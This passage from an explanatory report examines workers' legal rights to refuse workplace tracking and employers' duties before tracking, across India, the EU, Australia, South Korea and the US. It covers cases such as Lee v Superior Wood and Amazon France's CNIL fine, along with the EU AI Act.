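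The Act may also not cover what happens to footage sent abroad. It applies to processing inside India, but to processing elsewhere only if that processing is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. A robotics laboratory in California that trains a model on Indian footage may not offer any. The Act would still apply to the collection in India, so the best chance to enforce it may be before the footage leaves the factory.

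In January 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed cutting the time companies have to comply with the DPDP Act from 18 months to 12, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY seeks industry views on fast-tracking DPDP Act rollout*. That would have brought the main duties into force in November 2026. In September, Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026) still gave the deadline as May 2027.

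One smaller part of the system did start in November. Companies can now apply to become consent managers, registered services that let people give, review and withdraw consent. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asks whether the Data Protection Board, the regulator that has to register them, is ready. Even if it is, an online service for withdrawing consent may not help much when a tailor's supervisor tells her to put the camera back on.

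### The official inquiry and the unions

The ministry's known inquiry concerns filming in homes. In May 2026, government sources said the ministry was looking into Pronto, a company testing cameras on home-service jobs (Sharma, 2026, *Govt to look into Pronto's in-home AI recording pilot amid privacy concerns*). Pronto said it filmed only selected jobs with explicit consent. The Human Rights Research Center points out that Pronto's privacy rules protect mainly the customer and hardly mention the domestic worker who wears the camera.

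Accounts of the inquiry's scope vary. TechCrunch's *This startup is betting India’s gig economy can train the world’s robots* (2026) describes an inquiry into startups in general that film through home-service workers. OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, instead names Human Archive, a startup that puts camera headsets on gig workers. None of these accounts extends the inquiry to factories or reports a result.

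Maharashtra, the state where Ken India has its factories, set up a panel in June to draft rules for smart glasses and other wearable cameras. According to Mhamunkar's *Maharashtra Forms Panel To Frame SOP For Use Of AI-Powered Smart Glasses*, the panel had four months to send its recommendations to the state's Home Department. The panel's remit is security and privacy in general, rather than in workplaces specifically.

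Amarjeet Kaur, general secretary of the All India Trade Union Congress, objects to companies using workers to build automation that does not benefit those workers. She did not demand a ban on the technology, but told Arab News, "You have to protect the livelihood of everybody and the dignity of everybody." Data-protection law could not deliver all of that even when fully in force, because valid consent to filming would not guarantee anyone a job.

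### Has the practice reached factories elsewhere?

By December 2026 there was little evidence of head-camera filming in factories outside India. eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem* refers to manufacturing sites "across the Global South, particularly in India", but the reports on the filming do not identify a factory in another country. Pearl Global also operates in Bangladesh, Vietnam, Indonesia and Guatemala, but the published accounts place its trial only in India.

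The companies collecting footage are expanding. Xu has written that Build AI makes hardware to gather footage from around the world, although its public dataset identifies factories by number and does not give their countries. Human Archive has started collecting in Southeast Asia and the United States, where it is testing an offer of cleaning or cooking in exchange for footage. Objectways pays Americans to film their housework because its clients want robots that can handle American kitchens.

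## Can a worker lawfully refuse to be tracked?

The tailors who took off their head cameras at the Pearl factories had little legal protection. Workers in some other countries have more, though seldom a clear right to refuse. In the EU, most workers can object to tracking but cannot veto it. An Australian tribunal ruled that a sawmill could not dismiss a man for refusing a fingerprint scan, and South Korea's Supreme Court accepted that union officials may have been justified in covering some of their factory's cameras. Illinois employers must get a worker's signature before collecting biometric data, but they can make signing a condition of the job.

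### When is consent valid?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, allows an employer to use personal data only on one of six legal grounds. Consent is one of them. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain what makes it valid. The board brings together the EU's national regulators. On a production line, its main conditions would work like this:

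- **Freely given.** The worker has a real choice and does not suffer for refusing.
- **Specific.** The worker agrees to a stated purpose. Consent to a posture check does not cover a pace score.
- **Informed.** The worker knows who is collecting which data, and why.
- **Withdrawable.** Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, as IAPP's *Consent as legal basis for EU and U.K. employment* points out. If a worker agreed with one tick on a tablet, the employer can't demand a meeting with human resources to undo it.

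The worker must also signal agreement by a statement or a clear action, so continuing to work under a new camera is not consent. An employer can't use a signature to justify collecting data that isn't needed for the stated purpose.

The regulators' case against relying on employees' consent has four premises:

1. Consent counts only if a person can refuse it, or withdraw it, without suffering for it.
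2. An employee depends on the employer for a living.
3. Someone in that position is unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing reprisals or running a real risk of them.
4. Consent given under such pressure is not free.

The board concludes that employers should use a legal ground other than consent for most data processing at work. It mentions camera observation as an example of a request that employees are unlikely to feel free to refuse.

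The third premise is the one open to dispute, because it is a claim about how people behave. Six workers at the Danish brewery refused the sensors, but some of the nine who wore them may have been afraid to say no. An employer's good intentions don't rule this out, since a worker can feel pressure from a manager who would never punish anyone.

The board accepts that consent can be real in exceptional cases, where agreeing or refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew will be working in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Those who do mind are not penalised and get equivalent desks elsewhere until filming is over.

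A practical objection to the regulators' position is that an employer that can't use consent will look for a legal ground that doesn't require anyone's agreement, which may leave workers with less say than an imperfect consent form would have given them. But the employer then has to show that the tracking is necessary, which it might never have done if it had only collected signatures. Whether workers are better off depends on how strictly regulators check this.

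### A volunteer pilot on one line

Suppose a car-parts factory wants volunteers to test posture cameras for six weeks on a line with eight workers per shift. The team leader passes round a sign-up sheet. Anyone who doesn't sign moves to the packing area, which pays no shift bonus. The volunteers' consent is invalid because refusing costs money and the team leader can see who refused.

The factory could do much better by having an outside researcher collect the answers and keep the names from managers. Workers who decline could do the same job for the same pay at stations without cameras. Anyone could drop out on any day, and the researcher would delete their recordings. This comes close to the film crew example, although a manager could still work out who had declined by seeing who works at the stations without cameras.

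A camera that films the whole line is harder to justify, because everyone in the picture has to agree. Suppose each worker is as likely to refuse as those at the brewery, where 40 per cent did, and that they decide independently. The chance that all eight agree is:

0.60⁸ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 per cent

In the large Danish sensor study, 16 per cent of eligible workers did not take part. If workers refused at that rate and decided independently, the chance that all eight people in a group would consent is only about 25 per cent. Eight signatures out of eight may therefore be a sign that people did not feel free to refuse. Colleagues influence each other, which makes a unanimous answer more likely, but that influence can itself be a form of pressure.

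Consent to the pilot would not cover a permanent system. If the factory later put cameras on every line, it would have no equal station left to offer anyone who refused, so it would need a legal ground other than consent.

### How researchers ask

Researchers who film manual work must meet the same conditions. *IndEgo* (2025), a dataset from the Fraunhofer IPK research institute in Berlin and several German universities, contains 197 hours of video from camera glasses. Twenty people wore the glasses, for about ten hours each on average, while assembling, repairing and moving equipment at an industrial research facility.

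The researchers explained the project and their plan to publish the recordings, obtained written consent, and only then taught participants to use the glasses. They informed others who shared the workspace, and anyone who appeared in the background also gave written consent. They advised participants not to mention personal information while recording. Participants could choose whether the researchers thanked them by name.

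Even this consent has weaknesses. The participants included technicians, employees of the institute's workshop and some of the paper's co-authors, and people may feel obliged to help with a project run by their colleagues. Withdrawing is also difficult once the video is public, because the institute can delete its own copy but not copies others have downloaded. The procedure is also hard to extend to ordinary factories. The researchers decided against filming at other industrial sites, partly because of privacy and data protection.

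### A right to object, not a veto

In 2017, the regulators who preceded the European Data Protection Board advised employers to rely on "legitimate interests" instead of consent. The employer then weighs its own needs, such as preventing injuries, against workers' privacy. *WP 29 releases an extensive opinion on data processing at work*, a summary by the law firm Allen & Overy, lists three conditions: the processing must be necessary, there must be no less invasive means available, and the employer must inform the employee.

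A worker can then object under Article 21 of the GDPR, for reasons connected with their own situation. The employer must stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the worker's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. While it checks whose interests weigh more, the worker can demand that it store the data without using it. The employer normally has a month to reply.

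An assembler with a stiff hip might bend in an unusual way, so that a posture camera flags her every day and the alerts go to her team leader, who can guess that something is wrong with her. If she objects in writing, the employer makes the first decision, though it also bears the burden of proof. It could send the alerts only to her, leave her out of the system, or insist on keeping her in. Its argument for keeping her in would be strong if several people had been injured at her station, but weak if it merely wanted a complete dataset. If it rejects her objection, she can complain to the regulator or go to court.

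The legal ground the employer chooses therefore determines what a worker can do:

| Employer's legal ground | What the worker can do |
|---|---|
| Consent | Refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason |
| Legitimate interests | Object for personal reasons, which obliges the employer to stop or show compelling grounds |
| Contract or legal duty | Dispute that the tracking is necessary, but not use the right to object |

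An employer can't just choose the easiest legal ground for tracking. A regulator fined the accountancy firm PwC for wrongly relying on its staff's consent, according to Blake Morgan's *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent as a basis for processing*. For health data, and for biometric data used to identify people, legitimate interests are not enough. The employer must also meet a stricter condition, such as a specific duty under employment law or the worker's explicit consent. A factory that wants to introduce fatigue sensors may therefore have to ask for consent, though valid consent is hard to obtain at work.

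### The sawmill worker who kept his fingerprint

Jeremy Lee worked for just over three years as a casual general hand at a sawmill in Imbil, Queensland. In October 2017 his employer, Superior Wood, announced that staff would clock in and out with fingerprint scanners. Lee kept signing the paper attendance book instead. He told the company that he regarded his biometric data as private and worried that third parties could get hold of it. The company warned him three times and dismissed him in February 2018.

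A member of the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, at first found the dismissal fair. Lee appealed, and three other members overturned that decision in the Fair Work Commission's *Jeremy Lee v Superior Wood Pty Ltd* (2019). They reasoned as follows:

1. Under Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation may collect sensitive information only if the person consents and the collection is reasonably necessary for its work. Fingerprint data for automatic identification is sensitive information.
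2. Superior Wood argued that it had not broken this rule, because it never got Lee's fingerprint. The tribunal held that the rule also covers asking for the data, since a duty to obtain consent would otherwise be meaningless.
3. An order to hand over the data without consent was therefore unlawful, and disobeying it was not a valid reason for dismissal.
4. If Lee had agreed after the company threatened him with dismissal, his consent would probably not have been genuine.

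The last point resembles the European regulators' argument, but the Australian tribunal was considering an actual threat, so it did not need to presume that an employee would be afraid.

The tribunal also doubted that the company needed Lee's fingerprint. The scanner's supplier offered swipe cards and key fobs, and there was no evidence that Superior Wood had considered them. The paper sheets stayed in use for months after the dismissal. When a fire alarm went off in January 2018, after the scanners had officially come into use, managers relied on the sheets to check who was on site.

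The ruling protects only workers who refuse before the first scan, because the Privacy Act exempts employee records that an employer already holds. Once Superior Wood had a worker's fingerprint data, the Act no longer governed how it used or disclosed that data. The ruling also depends on the rules for sensitive information, so a worker who refuses a camera that only times tasks would probably need a different argument. The ruling did not make fingerprint scanners unlawful, and the rest of the workforce continued to use them.

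### Plastic bags over the cameras

A truck and bus maker in Gunsan, South Korea, began installing 51 security cameras in August 2015, after two thefts and two fires. The company is Tata Daewoo Commercial Vehicle, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court*. Thirty-two filmed the perimeter fence, 16 filmed the main facilities, including people at work, and three filmed the entrances. Workers looked small in the pictures, but anyone who knew them could recognise them.

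The company had not asked for the workers' consent or consulted its labour-management council. Of its roughly 1,350 workers, 1,026 signed a protest. Three officials of the metalworkers' union covered cameras with black plastic bags on four occasions, and the lower courts convicted them of obstructing the company's business. The Supreme Court of Korea treated the early and late occasions differently in *2018도1917* (2023).

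| Date | Cameras covered | Time covered | State of the system | Supreme Court's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2015 | All 51 | 5 days | Not yet running | Not justified |
| 18 December 2015 | All 51 | 5 days | Trial run | Not justified |
| 28 December 2015 | 12 that filmed people working | 9 days | Fully running | Arguably justified |
| 4 January 2016 | 14 that filmed people working | 22 days | Fully running | Arguably justified |

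The judges agreed with the lower courts that all four occasions met the definition of the offence, because protecting a site against theft and fire is a legitimate activity even if the company skipped the proper procedure. But Korean law excuses a justified act. The court asks whether the person had a legitimate aim, used suitable means and fairly balanced the interests on both sides. The act must also have been urgent and the only way to achieve the aim.

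Covering the cameras was not justified on the first two occasions, because the cameras were not yet in full use and the officials had also covered the fence cameras, which hardly monitored workers. By late December the company was filming people at work without a valid legal ground. This time the officials covered only cameras that filmed workers, and the bags caused no damage. They had also offered a compromise in which 16 cameras would run only at night, but the company refused without giving a good reason. The judges added that a violation of privacy is hard to repair afterwards.

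The court held that South Korean data protection law generally requires consent and that judges must interpret the exceptions strictly. An employer that relies on its own interests must show that they clearly override the workers' rights. The company had made no visible effort to find another way to guard its buildings during the day, while people were working there. The court also held that the company should have consulted the council about cameras that in effect monitor workers, even if it had bought them for security.

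The judges sent the case back to the Jeonju District Court to be decided again, without acquitting anyone. The Asia Business Daily headline that covering cameras installed without consent "is not work interference" therefore overstates the ruling. *사업장 내 CCTV 설치·운영에 대한 방해행위와 업무방해죄*, a Korean journal article on the ruling, argues for a rule close to the one in the headline. Under this rule, filming that is unlawful and seriously invades workers' privacy would not count as protected business, so workers who covered the cameras would not have to prove that they were justified.

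### Illinois and the signed release

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best-known American law on the subject. Before a company collects someone's biometric data, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. An employer can require workers to sign the release "as a condition of employment".

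Because of those words, the ultimatum that was unlawful in Lee's case would have complied with the Illinois Act if Superior Wood had given Lee the written explanation. The Act requires employers to tell workers about the collection, but does not protect the jobs of those who decline.

Employers take the Act seriously because workers can sue without proving that they suffered any harm. The damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since an amendment in 2024, a worker can recover them only once for repeated scans of the same kind. A factory that negligently scanned the faces of 500 workers without releases could owe:

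500 × $1,000 = $500,000

Much of the tracking in factories falls outside the Act. For example, a camera that measures only how far a worker bends collects none of the data the Act lists, unlike one that recognises the worker's face.

Colorado, Texas and Washington also have biometric privacy laws. Ogletree, an American law firm that advises employers, says such laws commonly require informed consent, generally with a signature. Connecticut, Delaware, New York and Maine have laws on electronic monitoring that mainly require employers to notify workers. Notice can help someone decide whether to take a job, but it doesn't give them a way to refuse the monitoring.

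### Objecting together in the United States

Apart from any privacy protections, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the US Supreme Court held that the Act barred Washington Aluminum from firing seven non-union workers who had walked out of its freezing machine shop in Baltimore.

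Three assemblers who together tell their manager that they object to location tags would have a good claim to the same protection, but one assembler who refuses a tag for purely personal reasons generally would not. The law protects workers who protest or walk out together, but not those who stay at work on full pay and follow only the instructions they like. An employer could argue that this exception covers people who keep working but leave their tags in a locker.

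In October 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, proposed going further. She wanted the board to presume that an employer broke the law if its surveillance as a whole would tend to discourage reasonable employees from acting together. Her acting successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. Because it was a prosecutor's policy, withdrawing it did not change the Act or the 1962 decision.

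Enforcement of the National Labor Relations Act is less certain than its wording suggests. Workers can't take a claim under these rules straight to court. They must file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board within six months, and the general counsel's office decides whether to pursue it. For most of 2025 the board did not have the three members it needs to decide cases. The Senate confirmed two new members that December.

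### What does a refusing worker risk?

Lee won his unfair dismissal case but did not get his job back. The tribunal awarded him A$24,117, in effect the most it could, while he estimated his lost income at more than A$72,000. In the Fair Work Commission's *Jeremy Lee v Superior Wood Pty Ltd* (2020), a new panel quashed an earlier refusal to reinstate him, partly because that decision had ignored his good record. After another hearing, the tribunal again refused to reinstate him, according to Mondaq's *When is reinstatement an appropriate remedy for unfair dismissal?* (2020). It found that his accusations against the company and its managing director had made a workable relationship impossible.

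In South Korea, the union officials risked a criminal record. The lower courts had fined them 700,000 won each, roughly $500, and more than seven years passed between the first plastic bag and the Supreme Court's decision. In the EU, a worker who objects in writing and keeps working risks less than one who takes off a sensor, because an employer may treat removing the sensor as disobedience. The GDPR protects a company's data protection officer from dismissal for doing the job, but it has no such rule for workers who object, whose protection comes from national employment law.

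Refusing to be tracked is riskiest in the United States, where most non-union employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. In India, an employer may not need consent under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 if it can show that the tracking is for an employment purpose.

Union membership can help or hurt a worker who refuses to be tracked. American union contracts usually allow dismissal only for "just cause", and an independent arbitrator can reverse a dismissal. The US Supreme Court also held in 1984, in the case of a driver who refused a truck with bad brakes, that a single worker who reasonably relies on a right in the contract counts as acting jointly. But arbitrators generally expect workers to follow an order first and complain afterwards, unless the order is dangerous. Many contracts also ban strikes, so union members could lose their jobs over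 a walkout like the one in Baltimore. In Illinois, courts have sent unionised workers' biometric claims to arbitration, because the union may already have agreed to the scanning on their behalf.

In several European countries, a works council can block a system before any individual has to object. In Gunsan, the union's negotiations helped to justify the last two occasions. A worker acting alone with a plastic bag would have found it much harder to show that there was no other way. Lee was the only one of about 400 employees in the company's group who asked for a different method. His brother, who was not his lawyer, spoke for him at the later hearings, and the panel in 2020 found that this had mostly harmed his case.

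## What must an employer do before tracking workers?

Jeremy Lee and the union officials in Gunsan objected to systems that their employers had already bought. In the EU and the UK, most of an employer's duties apply earlier, while the cameras are still a proposal. The employer has to find a legal ground for using the data, show that it needs the tracking, tell the workers and limit what it keeps. For most tracking systems it must also write an impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to the people whose data it uses. Regulators rarely see these documents unless someone complains, so the documents' usefulness depends largely on how honestly the employer fills them in.

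### Duties under data-protection law

Because consent is seldom valid at work, a factory will usually rely on its legitimate interests. It must first name a real and specific interest, such as preventing back injuries at the stations where workers fit car doors. "Operational excellence" is too vague to test. It must then show that no less intrusive measure would work about as well. Finally, it must weigh its interest against the effect on workers, considering whether they could reasonably expect such tracking.

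Some employers point instead to their legal duty to prevent injuries. EU law requires them to assess hazards at work, but not to film anyone. Preventing injuries is a good purpose, but cameras may not be necessary for it.

The employer must give workers a notice by the time recording starts. It has to name the employer, the purpose and the legal ground, and state who else will receive the data, how long the employer will keep them and what rights workers have. A camera symbol on the wall is not enough. Agency workers who join for a week need the same information as permanent staff.

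The employer may keep personal data only as long as the stated purpose requires. The GDPR lists factors for judging whether a new use of the data is compatible with that purpose, including the link between the two purposes, the relationship between the employer and the workers, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the people concerned. The consequences would count against a switch from preventing injuries to scoring pace, because a low score can cost a worker a bonus.

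An employer must carry out an impact assessment when its use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. In 2017 the EU's regulators published nine warning signs of high risk and advised that an assessment is usually needed when two are present. Tracking on a production line normally involves at least two, because it is systematic monitoring and employees depend on the organisation that monitors them.

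The assessment must describe the system and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to workers and set out measures against them. An employer with a data protection officer must ask for that officer's advice. Where appropriate, employers must also ask workers or their representatives for their views. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the employer must consult the regulator before tracking starts, and the regulator normally has eight weeks to reply.

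The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, so these duties are nearly the same there. In February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record attendance. The scans covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. The regulator found that Serco had not shown why it needed biometric data when ID cards or fobs would have worked. The Australian tribunal criticised Lee's employer for the same omission.

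### An impact assessment for a 40-person line

In a hypothetical car-seat factory, 40 people work on the assembly line in two shifts of 20, with one person at each workstation. They have reported eight back and shoulder injuries in two years. Management wants to run pose-estimation cameras at every station all year round.

The assessment starts with a specific purpose. The factory writes that it wants to find the stations where the job forces people into strained postures, so that engineers can change them. This wording excludes scoring individuals, whereas "improving safety and performance" would cover almost anything.

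The factory next considers less intrusive alternatives. An ergonomist visits all 20 stations. At 15 of them, the risk is low or the cause is obvious, such as a parts bin near the floor, and the factory can act without filming anyone. At the other five, the strain depends on which seat model comes down the line, and a short visit would miss much of it. The ergonomist thinks cameras could help there and that ten working days of filming would cover every model.

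Both versions of the plan would film whoever is at the station for an eight-hour shift. With 220 working days in a year, the amount of observation is:

original plan: 20 stations × 2 shifts × 8 hours × 220 days = 70,400 hours

revised plan: 5 stations × 2 shifts × 8 hours × 10 days = 800 hours

The revised plan requires about 1.1 per cent of the observation hours in the original. It may still miss a hazard, but management would have to explain why it needs the other 69,600 hours.

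The factory must also decide what data to keep. The camera calculates the angle of the worker's back, immediately deletes the picture and stores only the number of bends of more than 30 degrees that last at least four seconds. The employer's duties still apply even though the camera stores no video, because it processes joint positions. To keep the count from identifying any one worker, the factory has at least four people take turns at each station over the ten days and stores one total per station, without times or shifts.

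The assessment should also cover accuracy. If the cameras did no better than the system Papoutsakis and colleagues tested, only about 11 of 50 reported strong bends would be real. The ergonomist checks a sample of the reported bends by eye before anyone rebuilds a station based on the count.

The table sets out the remaining choices and the versions that would probably make the assessment fail.

| Question | Version that could pass | Version that would probably fail |
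|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find and change stations that cause strain | "Safety and performance" |
| Alternatives | An ergonomist visits first, and cameras cover only the unclear cases | Nobody considers any alternative |
| Data kept | One count per station | Video or joint positions linked to the shift roster |
| Access | The ergonomist and the workers' safety representative | Team leaders, human resources and the vendor |
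| Retention | No images, and counts for six months to compare a station before and after changes | A year of everything, in case it is useful |
| Discipline | No use in discipline, pay or appraisal | "Only in serious cases", without defining them |
| End date | The cameras come down after ten working days | The system runs until further notice |

Some risk remains. Somebody could set the cameras to store video, so the factory logs changes to the settings and removes the equipment at the end. Colleagues might guess whose stiff back raised a station's count, and some people will dislike being filmed even for ten days. These risks don't look high enough to require the regulator's involvement, although a regulator could disagree.

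The evidence for posture alerts is too weak to justify filming 40 people all year, even though a ten-day survey can't warn a worker at the moment of a bad bend. If a new seat model arrives, the employer can repeat the survey.

An otherwise good assessment can also fail if it comes too late. If the factory signs a three-year camera contract in March and writes the assessment in June, the comparison with other measures is a formality. If management later adds a pace score to the cameras, the risk changes, and the factory must review its assessment before using the new function.

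### Amazon's scanners in France

The leading European case on the limits of worker tracking concerns Amazon's French warehouses, where each employee carries a handheld scanner and every scan feeds indicators of quality, productivity and inactivity. Amazon listed 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. The CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, inspected the company in November 2019 after press reports, and in December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million.

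Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which decided the case on 23 December 2025. The court agreed with the CNIL about storage but not about the measurements. The table draws on CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) for the regulator's view and on PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* for the court's.

| Practice | CNIL, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
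|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun": flags an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Unlawful, because it monitors storage work to the second | Lawful, because it looks for handling errors in one type of task and does not impose a speed |
| "Idle time": flags a scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | Unlawful, because employees may have to justify any interruption | Lawful, because it ignores shorter pauses and does not restrict legal breaks |
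| "Latency": flags interruptions of less than ten minutes | Unlawful, for the same reason | Lawful, because it covers only the moments around scheduled breaks |
| Keeping all indicators for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive |

The CNIL and the court seem to have understood the latency indicator differently. The CNIL described it as measuring any interruption of one to ten minutes, while the court described it as measuring only the time just before and after a break. How intrusive a measurement is depends on such details, which an employee with a scanner cannot see.

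Amazon defended the indicators as tools for quality and safety but promised changes after the fine. According to an AFP report in SecurityWeek, it said it would stop the first indicator from signalling handling speeds and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes. The court later found the original 10-minute idle-time indicator lawful.

In the dispute over storage, the CNIL accepted that supervisors need live data to help someone in difficulty or move staff during a rush. For planning, training and appraisal, it thought a selection of data and weekly totals for each employee would be enough. The court held that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days for each of these purposes, and it called the breach serious negligence.

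Amazon did not contest several smaller breaches. It had not properly informed temporary workers until April 2020, its notices about video surveillance were incomplete, and several people shared one account with a weak password to view the video. The court reduced the fine to €15 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, reports that the indicators did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required, but that its undifferentiated storage breached data minimisation.

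### From the warehouse to the assembly line

The ruling on storage should apply to factories almost unchanged. An employer that stores cycle times, stoppages and defect counts must justify how long it keeps each of them for each purpose. A European plant that kept video for two months, as Toyota's American cameras did, would be storing it about twice as long as Amazon kept its indicators, and would need a good reason.

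The rulings on the three indicators are harder to apply to production-line cameras. The court accepted the indicators largely because each applied only in narrow circumstances, such as a gap of more than ten minutes. A camera that compares every cycle with a reference cycle has no such limit. On a line with four-minute cycles, it would make 120 comparisons per worker in an eight-hour shift, even if nothing went wrong. An alert that appears only when a cycle runs far over time is closer to what the court allowed. But the court also accepted an indicator that measures intervals of 1.25 seconds, so precise timing alone does not make a system unlawful.

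A scanner shows that somebody handled an item, while a camera can show that somebody limps, so workers' interests weigh more heavily in a factory. The employer's interests can weigh more heavily too, because preventing back injuries is a stronger reason to collect data than preventing misplaced parcels.

The ruling binds only French authorities. The Conseil d'État declined to refer any questions to the Court of Justice, which could have given an answer for the whole EU. A German or Polish regulator could still take the CNIL's original view.

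### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk and applies in addition to the GDPR. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data such as faces, voices or heart rates. A camera that rates how motivated an assembler looks is therefore illegal. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

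The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission interprets it narrowly in its February 2025 guidelines and does not accept general monitoring of stress at work as a safety use. Physical states such as pain or fatigue don't count as emotions under the Act, so the ban doesn't cover a sensor that detects a tired forklift driver. The sensor still needs a justification under data-protection law. The same is true of software that measures how far someone bends, unless the employer uses the movement to infer emotions.

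A second set of rules covers "high-risk" systems. At work, these include AI meant to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to decide on promotion or dismissal. The employer must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight of the system to competent people with the authority to intervene. Before using the system, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives, but the Act gives workers no right to refuse.

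Under the Act, the employer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless data-protection law requires otherwise. This can be compatible with data minimisation, because a log can record when the software ran without recording how each worker moved.

A camera system that scores named assemblers on pace would almost certainly be high-risk. The seat factory's ten-day survey probably would not be, because it evaluates workstations. Alerts about an individual's posture are harder to classify. An employer could describe them as health protection, but they also monitor a person's behaviour, especially when a team leader receives them.

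In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Systems already in use by the new date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer that installs a pace-scoring camera in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without the duties that a later buyer would have. Data-protection law applies to both employers.

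### The Commission's plans

Even when all these rules apply, they leave gaps. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out that a system can comply with data-protection law and still impose unreasonable targets. The AI Act also doesn't cover software outside its definition of AI, which could include a tablet program that gives everyone 240 seconds per job by a fixed rule.

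The most detailed legal rights on algorithmic management are in the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps. It gives them the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review important decisions and to contest those decisions. A courier on a delivery app can therefore have rights that an assembler with a timing tablet lacks. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law.

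The European Commission wants to address this in a Quality Jobs Act. In July 2026 it asked unions and employers how to make automated decisions more transparent and how to protect employees from excessive monitoring (*Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The consultation closed on 28 September. At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president in charge, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December.

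The content of the EU Quality Jobs Act was uncertain until late in the process. Pape's *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, noted that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas it was considering. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* said that the Commission had not confirmed whether there would be one directive or several. In a statement on industriAll Europe's website, the European Trade Union Confederation called for binding legislation, arguing that softer measures would not bring the change workers need.

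Aloisi and De Stefano want the new law to ban intrusive surveillance and require employers to assess risks to health, equality and autonomy, both before they introduce a system and while it runs. They also want a duty to suspend harmful systems, and they want employers to remain responsible when an outside vendor supplies the software. The last point matters in factories, where the people who know how a score works often work for the vendor.

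They also cite an October 2026 survey in which 42 per cent of small and medium-sized EU companies used AI or algorithmic management. Thirty-six per cent said they used it to monitor performance.

The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws. On the same timetable, factory workers would not get their new rights until around the end of 2031. Some countries may move sooner. The Greek labour ministry put a bill on AI at work before parliament in November 2026 (Καμήλαλης, 2026, *Στη Βουλή το νομοσχέδιο για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*).

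### The United States

No US federal law requires private employers to justify tracking workers or to assess the risks first. Some states impose some of these requirements, and California's are the closest to the European model. Its consumer privacy law has fully covered employees since 2023. Regulations in force since January 2026 require companies to complete a risk assessment before certain uses of personal data, including automated processing that infers an employee's performance, health or movements from systematic observation. Pose-estimation cameras on a production line fit that description well. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess systems that were already running when the regulations took effect.

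California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. An employer that uses software to decide pay, task allocation, promotion or dismissal will have to notify workers beforehand and explain the logic on request. Workers will also be able to opt out in some cases, though not if the employer offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. These rules cover only software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement. If an engineer reviews each flag and has the authority to reject it, as Nissan's account of its Mississippi plant suggests, the rules on decisions would probably not apply, but the risk assessment requirement would.

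The privacy law mainly covers companies with annual revenue above about $26 million, so many small factories are exempt. It leaves the company to weigh the risks and benefits, much as the GDPR does. Unlike the GDPR, it has no general requirement that every use of personal data have a legal ground.

In 2025, California legislators tried to go further with Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required employers to notify workers about software used in employment decisions and barred them from relying solely on it to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that the notices would cover even harmless tools. He wanted to see first how the new privacy rules worked. Another bill, AB 1331, would have restricted surveillance in places such as break rooms and changing rooms, but it did not pass that year.

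Illinois has a narrower law. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about promotion, discipline or dismissal, and they may not use AI in a way that discriminates. The law puts no such duty on an employer that records how people move but doesn't use AI to make decisions about them.

### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is closer to the European model than most American laws are. It requires companies to carry out an impact assessment before they use sensitive data, such as biometric or health information, or make automated decisions about people. They must keep the assessment for at least three years.

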